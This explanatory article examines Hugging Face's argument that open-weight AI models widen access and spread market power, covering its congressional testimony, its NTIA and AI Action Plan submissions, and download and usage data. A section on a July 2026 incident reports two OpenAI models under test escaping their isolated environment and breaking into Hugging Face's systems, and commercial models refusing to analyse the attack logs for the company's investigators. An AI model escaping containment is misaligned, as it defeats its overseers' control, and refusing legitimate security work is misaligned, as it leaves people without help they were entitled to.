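# Hugging Face's argument that open AI models widen access and spread market power

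## Hugging Face and its June 2023 testimony to Congress

Hugging Face is an American and French company that runs the most widely used website for sharing artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023 it has argued to governments and the public that openly released models let more people build with AI and keep a few large companies from dominating the market. Clément Delangue, its co-founder and chief executive, made this argument in testimony to the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 22 June 2023.

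### The company and the Hub

Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf started the company in 2016 to make a chatbot for teenagers. They published some of the chatbot's code, which became much more popular with developers than the chatbot was with teenagers, and the founders changed businesses. Their website, the Hub, now stores models, datasets and small demonstration applications that visitors can try in a browser. Florent Daudens, the company's press lead, explained in the Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI* that big technology companies, researchers and individuals develop models there and improve on existing ones.

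At the hearing, Delangue said the Hub had more than 200,000 open models, 5,000 of them added in the previous week, along with 50,000 datasets and 100,000 applications. By September 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the Hub had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, by Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026).

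Publishing and downloading on the Hub are free. Hugging Face makes money from subscriptions, which give companies private storage and access controls, and from renting out computers for running models. Its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million by July 2026, according to *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

Hugging Face gains when open models spread. A business that downloads a model needs somewhere to store its adapted copy and a machine to run it on, and Hugging Face sells both. A business that rents a model from OpenAI may need neither. Delangue therefore had a commercial interest in the position he argued for in 2023, as industry witnesses usually do.

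### Weights, APIs and the layers of the market

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download. A closed provider keeps its weights private and sells access through its own service, often through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. The customer never holds the model, so the provider can raise the price, alter the model or withdraw it. A customer with a downloaded copy can keep using the same version, move it to another cloud company, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to suit a particular task.

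"Open-source AI" has a stricter definition, which also requires the code, a free licence and information about the training data. Delangue, like many others in this debate, often uses the phrase loosely for open-weight models. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, Hugging Face acknowledged that people disagree on what counts as an open-source model, and described release options ranging from fully closed to fully open.

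An AI product depends on several layers of markets. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy processors in bulk and rent out computing time. Developers use computing time and training data to make models. Distribution services, including the Hub, make the models available, and application companies build the products that the public sees. Publishing a model's weights directly affects only the model layer. Fifty firms could build services on the same free model and all rent computing time from the same three cloud companies. Those companies would then hold much of the power that the model's developer had given up.

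Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) went further in their critique, *Open for Business*. They found that powerful companies were using the rhetoric of "open" AI to expand their market power, and that investing in it let these companies set development standards and benefit from outside contributors' free labour.

### The market and the debate in mid-2023

Delangue testified less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their leading models private. Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, but someone had leaked them to the public. Two weeks before the hearing, VentureBeat reported, senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak and named spam, fraud, malware and harassment among the possible misuses. A Google researcher, meanwhile, had argued in a leaked memo that open-source developers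 were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. Lawmakers were considering whether to require AI developers to have a licence. Six days before Delangue addressed market power at the hearing, the policy consultants Slater and Masiello (2023) gave "It Depends" as their headline answer on the subject in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*

### Three claims for access

Delangue (2023) claimed in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* that access lets outsiders study and audit AI systems, lets more professions and firms build with them, and encourages competition. He supported some of these claims better than others.

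His fullest argument was that researchers with access to models and training data can better understand and audit systems and reduce their risks. His best example was a method that University of Maryland researchers developed for watermarking machine-written text, using Meta's open language model OPT. Before each new word, software uses the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into a favoured list and a disfavoured one, then raises the scores of the favoured words. Readers notice little, but a program with the sorting rule can detect the watermark by counting more favoured words than chance would produce. To build this, the researchers had to alter the scores that the model assigns to every possible next word, which they could not have done through an API that returns only finished text.

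His other example is weaker. A Stanford University study had graded model developers against a draft of the European Union's AI Act. Delangue reported that many developers, including Anthropic, scored under 25%, and that only BigScience, a research collaboration that included Hugging Face, scored above 75%. But many of the draft's requirements concerned disclosure, so a developer that publishes nearly everything has a large advantage, and a high score is weak evidence that its model is safe.

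Delangue wrote that people in different professions can learn where AI is useful to them only by experimenting with it, adapting it and fine-tuning it, which requires access. He pointed to Hugging Face tools such as AutoTrain, which lets people without technical skills train and deploy a language-processing model. At the hearing, he also described marble cutters who use AI to identify material and print shops that generate images for T-shirts and phone covers, according to the official record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said that 15,000 companies and other organisations were building AI features with Hugging Face's help. These cases make it plausible that access widens use, but they do not show how much of that use depended on open weights, since a print shop can also buy images from a closed provider.

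Delangue makes the competition claim in one short paragraph of the written testimony. He wrote that a few well-resourced organisations dominate AI and give limited or no open access to their new systems, including those built on open research. To encourage competition, he argued, the country should let many people contribute to "the breadth of AI progress across useful applications", rather than only letting a select few improve "the depth of more capable models".

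Depth here means how capable the best models are, and breadth means how many different jobs people use AI for and how many people use it. Delangue illustrated the idea when Representative Ted Lieu of California asked whether large language models could ever be profitable. He replied that companies mostly used smaller, specialised models, which cost less to run, and that a bank's customer-service chatbot, for example, does not need to explain the meaning of life.

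Having many small models produces more competition the better they can replace large ones. If the bank's chatbot works about as well on a free small model, the seller of the large model has to keep its price down or lose the bank, but small models will not help the bank bargain if it needs the most capable model available. Delangue offered no evidence on how often each case arises. His competition paragraph contains no market shares, prices or counts of customers who switched suppliers, and it does not name the dominant organisations.

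In his opening statement at the hearing, Delangue went further. He said that open science and open source spread the economic gains from AI by letting hundreds of thousands of small firms build with it, and that they help civil society, academia and policymakers counterbalance big private companies. On 21 September 2023, he appeared on the POLITICO Tech podcast episode *The Hugging Face case for open AI* (2023). According to the episode's summary, he views open-source AI as necessary to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power. He told TIME the same year that the biggest risk to society was power and understanding "concentrated in the hands of a few". That worry is partly political, and in the same interview he argued that regulators cannot regulate what they cannot see into.

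Shahin Farshchi, the witness beside him, gave more concrete testimony about the market. Farshchi was a partner at Lux Capital, the venture capital firm that had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, so he had a financial interest in the company. He told the committee that the most advanced generative models cost more than $100 million to train, and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had attracted most of the money invested in AI startups because the startups needed their computers. He said Google and Microsoft were investing in startups on condition that the startups spend the money on the investor's own computing services. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that about three private companies had the computing capacity to build large language models.

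If Farshchi and Lofgren were right, market power in 2023 was most concentrated in cloud computing, which published weights do not open to competition. Published weights spare a small firm the cost of training a model from scratch, but the firm still needs hardware to run the model.

### What Delangue asked for

One of Delangue's requests did address computing. He supported the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed public pool of computing power and data for researchers, and asked for resources for small businesses and startups doing research in the public interest. Farshchi also supported NAIRR, partly because he hoped it would help rivals of the three cloud companies. Since January 2024, a pilot programme has awarded more than 150 grants of resources, according to NYU's *NAIRR 'Essential' to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*. A bill to make NAIRR permanent failed in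 one Congress, and Representative Jay Obernolte reintroduced it in the next. The House Science Committee later adopted amendments to the bill by voice vote, according to the committee's Republicans.

Delangue also asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST had written a general framework for managing AI risks, and he wanted it to have enough staff to write versions for particular kinds of system, such as language models. He argued that every AI system, open or closed, needs detailed documentation of its models, datasets and other main components. He offered the Hub's model cards, which are standard descriptions of a model, as a template, and said the Hub had over 250,000 of them. Such a documentation rule would create little work for Hugging Face and much more for closed providers, though that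 is not a reason to reject it.

### The concession about misuse

Delangue acknowledged that "a fully open system with broader access can attract malicious actors." He also wrote that fully closed systems can hide illegal or harmful data from researchers and auditors, and that people can misuse any system, whatever its level of access. His approach, which he called ethical openness, combined documentation, community moderation and gated access, in which a developer decides who may download a model.

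Gating controls who first downloads a model but does little to control what happens next. A few months earlier, Meta had chosen who received LLaMA's weights, but a leak made that choice irrelevant. Moderation is only as good as the effort the platform puts into it. In July 2026, Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter questioning Delangue about the third-party tools on the Hub. The letter cited *Unmoderated By Design*, an investigation by the research group AI Forensics into how Hugging Face enables non-consensual intimate imagery.

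### Matheny's objection and Delangue's reply

Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, made the most direct challenge at the hearing. He wanted developers to assess the risks of very large models before training them. Before deploying the models, developers would also run safety evaluations and red-team tests, in which specialists try to make a model do harm. He also wanted companies to report very large training runs, such as those of more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

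Representative Brian Babin of Texas asked how the country could keep basic research open and still protect national security. Matheny answered that the largest models might help people develop cyber or biological weapons or spread disinformation on a massive scale, and that nobody yet understood these risks well. He said the government should therefore require some testing before anyone publishes such a model, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back". If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model's weights, it cannot add a filter to the copies or shut them down, as a closed provider could with its own service.

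Delangue added that secrecy and attempts to hurt open science slow the United States down more than they slow China, and he thought this had been happening for the past few years. He gave no figures for the comparison. His argument also misses much of Matheny's proposal, which would still let developers publish models that passed a test. It would be stronger if testing were so slow or expensive that small developers gave up on releasing models, but Delangue did not argue that.

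It is also not clear that many of them would have had to test anything. Matheny's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was for the reporting rule, and he named no threshold for testing, but the figure suggests the scale he had in mind. Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly 1/180 of Matheny's figure.

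The two men had already disagreed about what the government should regulate. Delangue told the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, that rules should apply to particular uses in risky sectors, as they do for ordinary software. Matheny thought this would be difficult for large general-purpose models because regulators may not know the dangerous uses in advance.

Lieu, who said he generally supported open source, raised a different doubt about the argument on American leadership. He asked how the country could stay ahead if its competitors could copy everything. Delangue replied that the United States led because of open science, and that the T in ChatGPT stands for "transformer", a design that Google researchers had published in a 2017 paper. Lieu did not object to open research. But a rival that has only a paper describing a method must still pay to train a model, while a rival with published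 weights gets one already trained. Lieu said he did not know how AI companies would make money if they made everything open source, and that he would like to hear more about it later.

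## The 2024 response to the NTIA and how open weights are meant to spread market power

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public about open-weight models. In its response, Hugging Face explained the economics more fully than Delangue had in Congress.

### What the NTIA asked

In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The term covers large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The department's NTIA published its questions on 21 February 2024 in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* and gave people five weeks to answer.

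Many of the questions concerned misuse, but the NTIA also worried that innovation would suffer if only a few organisations had access to such models. It thought open weights might help smaller firms compete in markets where AI models are a critical input, and it asked how open weights benefit competition. Hugging Face answered that question directly and made related points about safety and how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. It skipped a question about how open weights change competition in industries such as healthcare, marketing and education.

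### Reusing a trained model

Hugging Face argued that downloading a trained model lets a company put the money it would have spent on training into its own products, a benefit that matters most to start-ups and small businesses. If enough of them do this, more firms sell AI products and customers have more choice.

But a company that rents a model through an API does not pay to train one either. Using open weights saves it the difference between its API bill and the cost of running its own copy, and a small user may end up paying more. Hugging Face partly allowed for this when it wrote that cost and customisation increasingly favour open models over managed services for companies with enough expertise.

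Reuse has a clearer advantage in security of supply. The NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the report that followed the consultation, notes that established companies may cut off API access to start-ups that threaten them. They cannot cut off a start-up that has its own copy of the model. Providers also retire models for ordinary business reasons. The data company Databricks withdrew its open model DBRX from its pay-per-token service on 30 April 2025, according to its *April 2025* (2025) release notes, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running it.

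Reuse does less to increase competition among the developers of the underlying models. Slater and Masiello pointed out that everyone who builds on Meta's LLaMA is stuck with the design choices Meta made in training it, whereas a programmer can rewrite any part of an open-source program.

### Keeping data and choosing hardware

Hugging Face expected that as computing power for training got cheaper, high-quality data would likely become the next source of monopoly. A closed provider can see its customers' prompts, documents and corrections. If it trains on them, its model improves and attracts more customers, who bring more data. A company that runs its own copy of an open model sends the provider none of this data, and can pool data with partners on terms they choose.

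This privacy also disadvantages open developers. The NTIA noted that they generally do not receive the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their models. A hospital that keeps its data to itself withholds it from challengers as well as from the market leader. Large firms also keep the data they already hold. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists Google's web index and YouTube, Meta's social platforms and OpenAI's huge base of subscribers.

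Hugging Face argued that developers have adapted open models to run on single graphics processors and even on ordinary computer chips, so users depend less on cloud companies. The argument holds for small models. DBRX has 132 billion weights, which at two bytes each fill 264 gigabytes of memory. Running it takes at least four of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to MSPoweruser's *Databricks' $10 million-worth new DBRX open-source language models are finally here*. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even if engineers compressed each weight to half a byte, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 H100s. Most companies that want to run a model that large will have to rent the machines, probably from a cloud company.

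### Changing supplier

Hugging Face also said that companies using open models can change them as needed without being locked into a hosting contract. Several hosts can offer the same weights, so if one raises its price, a customer can switch to another and keep the same model. Taboga explains that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the rent for processors limited what anyone could charge for it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, R1's closest competitor on reasoning tasks.

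Moving from a closed model to an open one is harder. Taboga says a customer must rebuild things such as conversation histories, software integrations, access permissions and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. A large saving can still justify the work. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Open weights make it easy for a customer to change host, but the customer may still find it hard to change model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analysed a market in which a developer chooses its licence fee and how open to be, a second company adapts the model for users, and a rival model arrives later. The second company gets better at working with the first model, so it has a reason to stay when the rival appears. The developer would find it harder to keep that company if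 its experience carried over to the rival model.

### When running a model becomes cheaper than renting one

To estimate how much use would justify running its own copy, a company can divide the monthly cost of running the model by the API's price per million tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that a server with eight processors rents for $24 an hour, or $17,520 a month, and the company spends another $10,000 a month on part of an engineer's time. The API prices below are those Taboga reports for July 2026, for use in which three-quarters of the tokens are input.

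| API the company would otherwise use | Average price per million tokens | Break-even, server only | Break-even, server and engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | $10.00 | 1.8 billion tokens a month | 2.8 billion tokens a month |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $2.15 | 8.1 billion tokens a month | 12.8 billion tokens a month |

If a customer-service conversation uses 2,000 tokens, 2.8 billion tokens a month is 1.4 million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the open model does the job as well, fits on the server and uses no more tokens. Kimi K3 would not meet the last condition in many comparisons, because it produced about 130 million tokens on a set of tests where the median model produced 63 million.

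Small users can still benefit, because other companies will run the model for them. If the server can process 10 billion tokens a month (again an illustrative figure), a company with one server could not beat the GLM-5.2 price after paying its engineer. A host that fills the same server with many customers' requests pays $1.75 per million tokens in rent. At the prices in the table, a shop that uses 10 million tokens a month would pay $21.50 for GLM-5.2 and $100 for Opus 4.8.

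Companies that never switch may gain as well. A company might use 5 billion tokens a month and pay $50,000 for a closed model, when running an open one would cost $27,520. If switching would cost the equivalent of $10,000 a month and the closed model's better quality is worth another $5,000, the company is better off switching whenever the closed provider charges more than $42,520. It can therefore ask for a discount of about $7,500 a month, though it has this bargaining power only if the provider believes it would leave.

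### Whether rivals can copy closed models cheaply

Hugging Face told the NTIA that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. It gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which BigScience's BLOOM and Meta's OPT followed in 2022. If this continues, a closed provider will have only a limited time to charge a high price for any one ability.

As evidence on cost, Hugging Face cited a report that Databricks had trained DBRX for $10 million. It concluded from this that cost and trade secrets were unlikely to limit "top-performing models" to their current developers.

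That description of DBRX is generous. Databricks reported in *Introducing DBRX* that the model beat or matched GPT-3.5 on nearly every test. But it trailed GPT-4, then about a year old, on a broad test of academic knowledge (73.7% to 86.4%) and on school mathematics (72.8% to 92%). It narrowly beat GPT-4 on a programming test.

The $10 million figure, which came from a Databricks vice-president, also leaves out much of the cost. Databricks used 3,072 H100 processors. At an illustrative rent of $2 per processor-hour, two months of training would cost about $9 million, so the figure probably covers little besides the machines. Databricks said the project built on months of experiments and years of work on language models. Denain and Wu, of the research group Epoch AI, explain that companies pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release before the final training run. A rival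 can skip some, but not all, of that work if others publish what they learned.

Whether training costs are falling depends on the model, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. By early 2024, Databricks needed 3.7 times less computing than ten months earlier to reach about the same score on its own tests. Taboga reports an estimate of $79 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. Taboga also reports DeepSeek's figures for R1, which are about $5.6 million for the underlying model and $294,000 for a later stage of training. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research, and other analysts have questioned them, but even at several times the reported cost, R1 would have been much cheaper to train than GPT-4.

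Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data through July 2026 to show that the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did, after inflation. An earlier Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford.

More developers reach any given level as time passes. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size Matheny had mentioned to Congress, to February 2025, and its trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Some will come from the same companies, so there will be fewer competitors than models. Falling costs therefore support Hugging Face's argument where customers would be content with last year's best model, but not its claim about top-performing models, which fewer organisations can afford to train.

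### The comparison with open-source software

Hugging Face also argued from the history of open-source software. It cited estimates that such software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users but would cost only a little over $4 billion to recreate, and concluded that investment in open technology returns more than a thousand times its value elsewhere in the economy.

The estimates come from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They calculated that writing every widely used open-source package again, once, would cost $4.15 billion, according to The Decoder's *Study*. Then they imagined that open-source software did not exist and that each company had to write its own version of every package it used. If package *i* costs *c<sub>i</sub>* to write and *n<sub>i</sub>* companies use it, the two totals are:

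- Writing each package once: Σ *c<sub>i</sub>* = $4.15 billion
- Every company writing its own: Σ *c<sub>i</sub>n<sub>i</sub>* = $8.8 trillion

A $1 million package used by 2,000 companies adds $1 million to one total and $2 billion to the other. The ratio of the totals, about 2,100, is the average number of companies that use a package, with expensive packages counting for more.

The $8.8 trillion is not a return on investment, because nobody receives it and nobody would spend it. Without a free package, some company would write one and sell it to the rest. Whitacre (2024) points out in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* that an appendix to the working paper includes an estimate based on that assumption, which is $177 million. That is less than the cost of writing the packages once, so the thousandfold payoff disappears.

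The calculation counts the companies that use a package, so neither figure measures market shares. The result would be the same whether those companies had one supplier of related services or fifty. Slater and Masiello gave the example of Android, which is open source, although Google keeps considerable control of it and the mobile market remains concentrated.

### Who controls everything else

Hugging Face conceded several points that weaken its case. It said that available weights may not be accessible to people who lack the computing power or skill to host a model. It thought a well-resourced API greatly increases availability for people who need no customisation. It also acknowledged that being first to market gives closed systems a strong economic advantage. It wanted openness to cover datasets and how developers train and deploy a model, as well as the weights.

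David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West drew a much harsher conclusion from similar facts in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They argued that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI, because large firms still have the computing power, the data and the means of reaching customers. They wrote in the 2023 version, which the NTIA quoted, that the cost of computing is a significant barrier to reusing even the most open systems.

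They also argued that openness can serve a large company's strategy. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, a reporter asked why Microsoft would support a model that might reduce the value of its investment in OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson said that offering developers a choice would help extend its position as the "go-to cloud platform for AI work." Databricks also had a business reason to release DBRX because, as VentureBeat noted, it mainly built and hosted custom models. DBRX's licence forbids using it to train other models or in services with more than 700 million monthly users, according to Halfacree's *Databricks Releases DBRX, a State-of-the-Art Generative AI LLM*. These terms protect Databricks from some of the competition that open weights are supposed to create.

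Supporters of open weights can reply that concentration in cloud computing is no reason to accept it in models. A customer who must rent from one of three cloud companies is still better off choosing among many models and hosts than taking whichever model the cloud company controls. The developer's motive makes little difference to that customer, who keeps the downloaded copy even if the developer later changes its strategy. A free product can also increase demand for the products around it. Taboga gives the example of free web-server software, which helped create the commercial internet and a larger market for databases and cloud computing.

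Much of the remaining disagreement is about who collects the gains. The Abundance Institute told the NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that open models increase competition among models and distribute "value creation to other layers". Widder and colleagues could accept this and still object that a few firms own those layers. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, while the use of open models grew fast. Open models clearly did not prevent that rise, though they did not cause all of it.

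Slater and Masiello took a middle position. They thought the result would depend on whether smaller developers could make models good enough for most uses, even if large companies kept the best ones. They also thought markets might concentrate around services that complement free models, and suggested public datasets and computing to help new developers. Their view fits the evidence better than either general claim. Open weights can push down the price of a model when other models are good enough and several companies can host them, but they have much less effect when either condition fails.

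### What the NTIA concluded

The NTIA received 332 comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict open weights or that it should never restrict them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew, possibly by restricting access.

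The NTIA wrote in its summary that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers," but in its chapter on competition it called the effects uncertain. It thought open weights were unlikely to change the market for advanced models much, because developers also need computing power and other resources, but that they might make the market for applications more competitive. To illustrate the gap in resources, it compared the $2.6 billion requested over six years for NAIRR, the public computing programme Delangue had supported, with the more than $7 billion Meta expected to spend on processors in 2024 alone.

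The NTIA also warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it is, with many companies offering AI while a few control most of the computing power and skilled staff. It advised the government to track how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones. Hugging Face had not estimated that delay, saying only that timelines vary.

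## The company's case in 2025 and 2026 and the evidence on who makes and uses open models

In March 2025, Hugging Face made its argument to a new administration that was preparing an AI Action Plan. Over the next year and a half, Delangue spoke more directly about the power of a few companies, while Chinese developers became the main suppliers of open models.

### The AI Action Plan

In its response to the White House, Hugging Face (2025) repeated much of what it had told the NTIA about cost, customisation and lock-in. It again treated the Harvard estimates of open-source software's value as a return on investment. It gave more weight than before to national leadership, arguing that investing in open software would help the United States set global standards.

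Hugging Face also extended its earlier warning about data. Publishers were licensing their material to closed developers in deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The company said good data could therefore cost at least as much as the computing for a leading model, and that small open developers might not be able to afford it. It asked for public datasets, tax incentives for organisations that contribute to them, and a share of publicly funded computing for open-source projects. These requests address the cost of making new models, which access to existing weights does little to reduce.

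Hugging Face also said open models had caught up with closed ones and sometimes passed them. Its main example was OlympicCoder, its own small model, which had outperformed Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The company described the test once as mathematics and once as coding. Doing better at either one does not mean a customer could replace Claude with OlympicCoder for general work.

The White House published the plan in July 2025 and accepted much of Hugging Face's case. It noted that start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, and that many businesses and governments have data they cannot send to one. Under the plan, each developer decides whether to release its weights, but the government is to support open models, partly by widening access to computing through NAIRR.

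### Delangue's argument in 2026

By June 2026, Delangue was calling the concentration of power, capabilities and wealth AI's biggest risk. In July he warned against four or five giants controlling the technology, according to Begeek's *Pourquoi l'IA open source devient le vrai bras de fer du moment* (2026). He had told TIME something similar in 2023, but he could now point to what customers were doing. Companies start with a leading API, he said, then look at open models when growth pushes up the bill. The Chinese journalist 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, quoted him as saying that a technology company would not want to outsource its core abilities to a black-box API it cannot control. About half of the Fortune 500 use the Hub, but they may still run most of their AI work on closed models.

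In August, Delangue told CNBC that Chinese labs were "clearly dominating on open models" and might lead at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He thought they were gaining because they build on each other's published work, while the big American labs are "building in silos" (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). In 2023 he had told Congress that openness kept the United States ahead. The two claims are consistent if openness helps whichever country's labs practise it. But Chinese labs can also build on what American labs publish, which worried Lieu at the hearing.

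### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face's own example came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the company's infrastructure. Delangue blamed the incident on engineering mistakes. Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, but it says that commercial American models refused to process them. The logs contained attack code, and the models' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines, and Delangue told CBS that it had defended itself with an open model.

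A company that rents a model also accepts the provider's rules for using it, and may discover only in an emergency that those rules block legitimate work. Switching to another closed provider may not help if it has similar filters. This is a stronger example of dependence than a price rise, because Hugging Face could not have solved the problem by paying more.

Closed providers could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance. Attackers can also run GLM-5.2 without a provider watching, so the freedom that helped Hugging Face carries a risk. The incident is a reason to keep a capable open model available for such work, but one emergency is little evidence of how often companies run into these limits.

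### What a download measures

Most of the evidence on open models comes from download counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that the Hub counts a request for a model's files as a download, even when the request comes from automated software. A program that fetches a model every time it runs a test can therefore add thousands of downloads, while a bank that serves a million customers from one downloaded copy may add only one. The Hub's count also excludes copies that cloud companies keep for their customers and downloads from other sites such as ModelScope.

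Download counts lean heavily towards small models. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The leader was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so software can compare them. It had 255 million downloads, 9.1% of the sample's total, though its share of the money or computing in AI is plainly smaller. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion weights have 83% of all-time downloads and those with over 100 billion have 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The models that compete most directly with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best are in the over-100-billion group.

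Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to remove some of the noise in download counts. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face, and the team had the company's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. To estimate current popularity, they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because old models that software fetches automatically would otherwise have distorted the result. A later draft of the paper calls its findings "download-based" concentration, which is a more careful term than market power.

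### Which countries' models people download

The most widely quoted figure is that Chinese models have 41% of Hub downloads. News reports in August 2026 gave it as the share for the past year, but it comes from a report Hugging Face (2026) published in March. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, the figure covers February 2025 to February 2026, when the American share was 36.5%. Other counts produce different shares.

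| Count | Period | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Hub downloads | 41% | 36.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | Models created in that year, repeat downloads removed | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | 56% | 35% |

The shares in the second row are low because the researchers put unaffiliated users (33.8%) and international or online groups (23.8%) in separate categories. Without those categories, China has 40% of the remainder and the United States 37%, close to Hugging Face's figures. Lambert and Brand find a larger Chinese lead because they count only text-generating language models from prominent developers. In *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025)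 looked at recently uploaded models and found a Chinese share between these extremes.

China leads in all these counts. Lambert and Brand find that total downloads of Chinese language models passed those of American ones in late July 2025. This is good evidence that China leads in open models, but the studies exclude closed models, so they can't show who leads in AI as a whole.

### Which developers' models people download

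Longpre and colleagues measured concentration partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 0.1 for a market split equally among ten developers and 1 for a market held by one. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Then Stability AI released its image model Stable Diffusion, thousands of people published their own adaptations, and concentration fell. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half, even when the researchers credited adapted models to the developers of the originals. This shift is the best evidence for Hugging Face's claim that openness lets more people take part.

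In 2025 concentration rose again, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models together took 14% of downloads in the year to August. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, more than twice the 71.2 million for the next eight major organisations combined. By March, Qwen had 46% of all downloads in their count.

Alibaba said in August 2026 that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face had counted about 2 billion for the year so far, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Even the lower count is about three times the 645 million downloads that Google and Meta had together.

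Downloads are also concentrated in a few models. In its March 2026 report, Hugging Face wrote that the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, had 49.6% of downloads, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeated the claim. The count of 200 seems to be a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, which they found by combining the top 200 from each of 265 weeks. Those 2,875 were still only about 0.15% of the models then on the Hub. By August 2026, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories had 99.2% of downloads, according to theCUBE Research. The Hub's total of 3 million models therefore greatly overstates how many suppliers a customer would seriously consider.

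### Use and revenue

Tokens processed are a better measure of use than downloads. The most detailed public data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese developers' share of the tokens processed by leading open models on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek had 31.1% and Xiaomi 27.2%, so use depended less on Qwen than downloads did.

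In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by tokens had open weights, and DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). 龙 reported that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform where developers run web applications.

These platforms probably make open models look more popular than they are. A company that uses only OpenAI's models can buy from OpenAI directly, so its requests never reach OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues chose not to rely on OpenRouter because its users and models are a limited selection, skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. But OpenRouter also misses use on private servers, which would make open models look less popular than they are.

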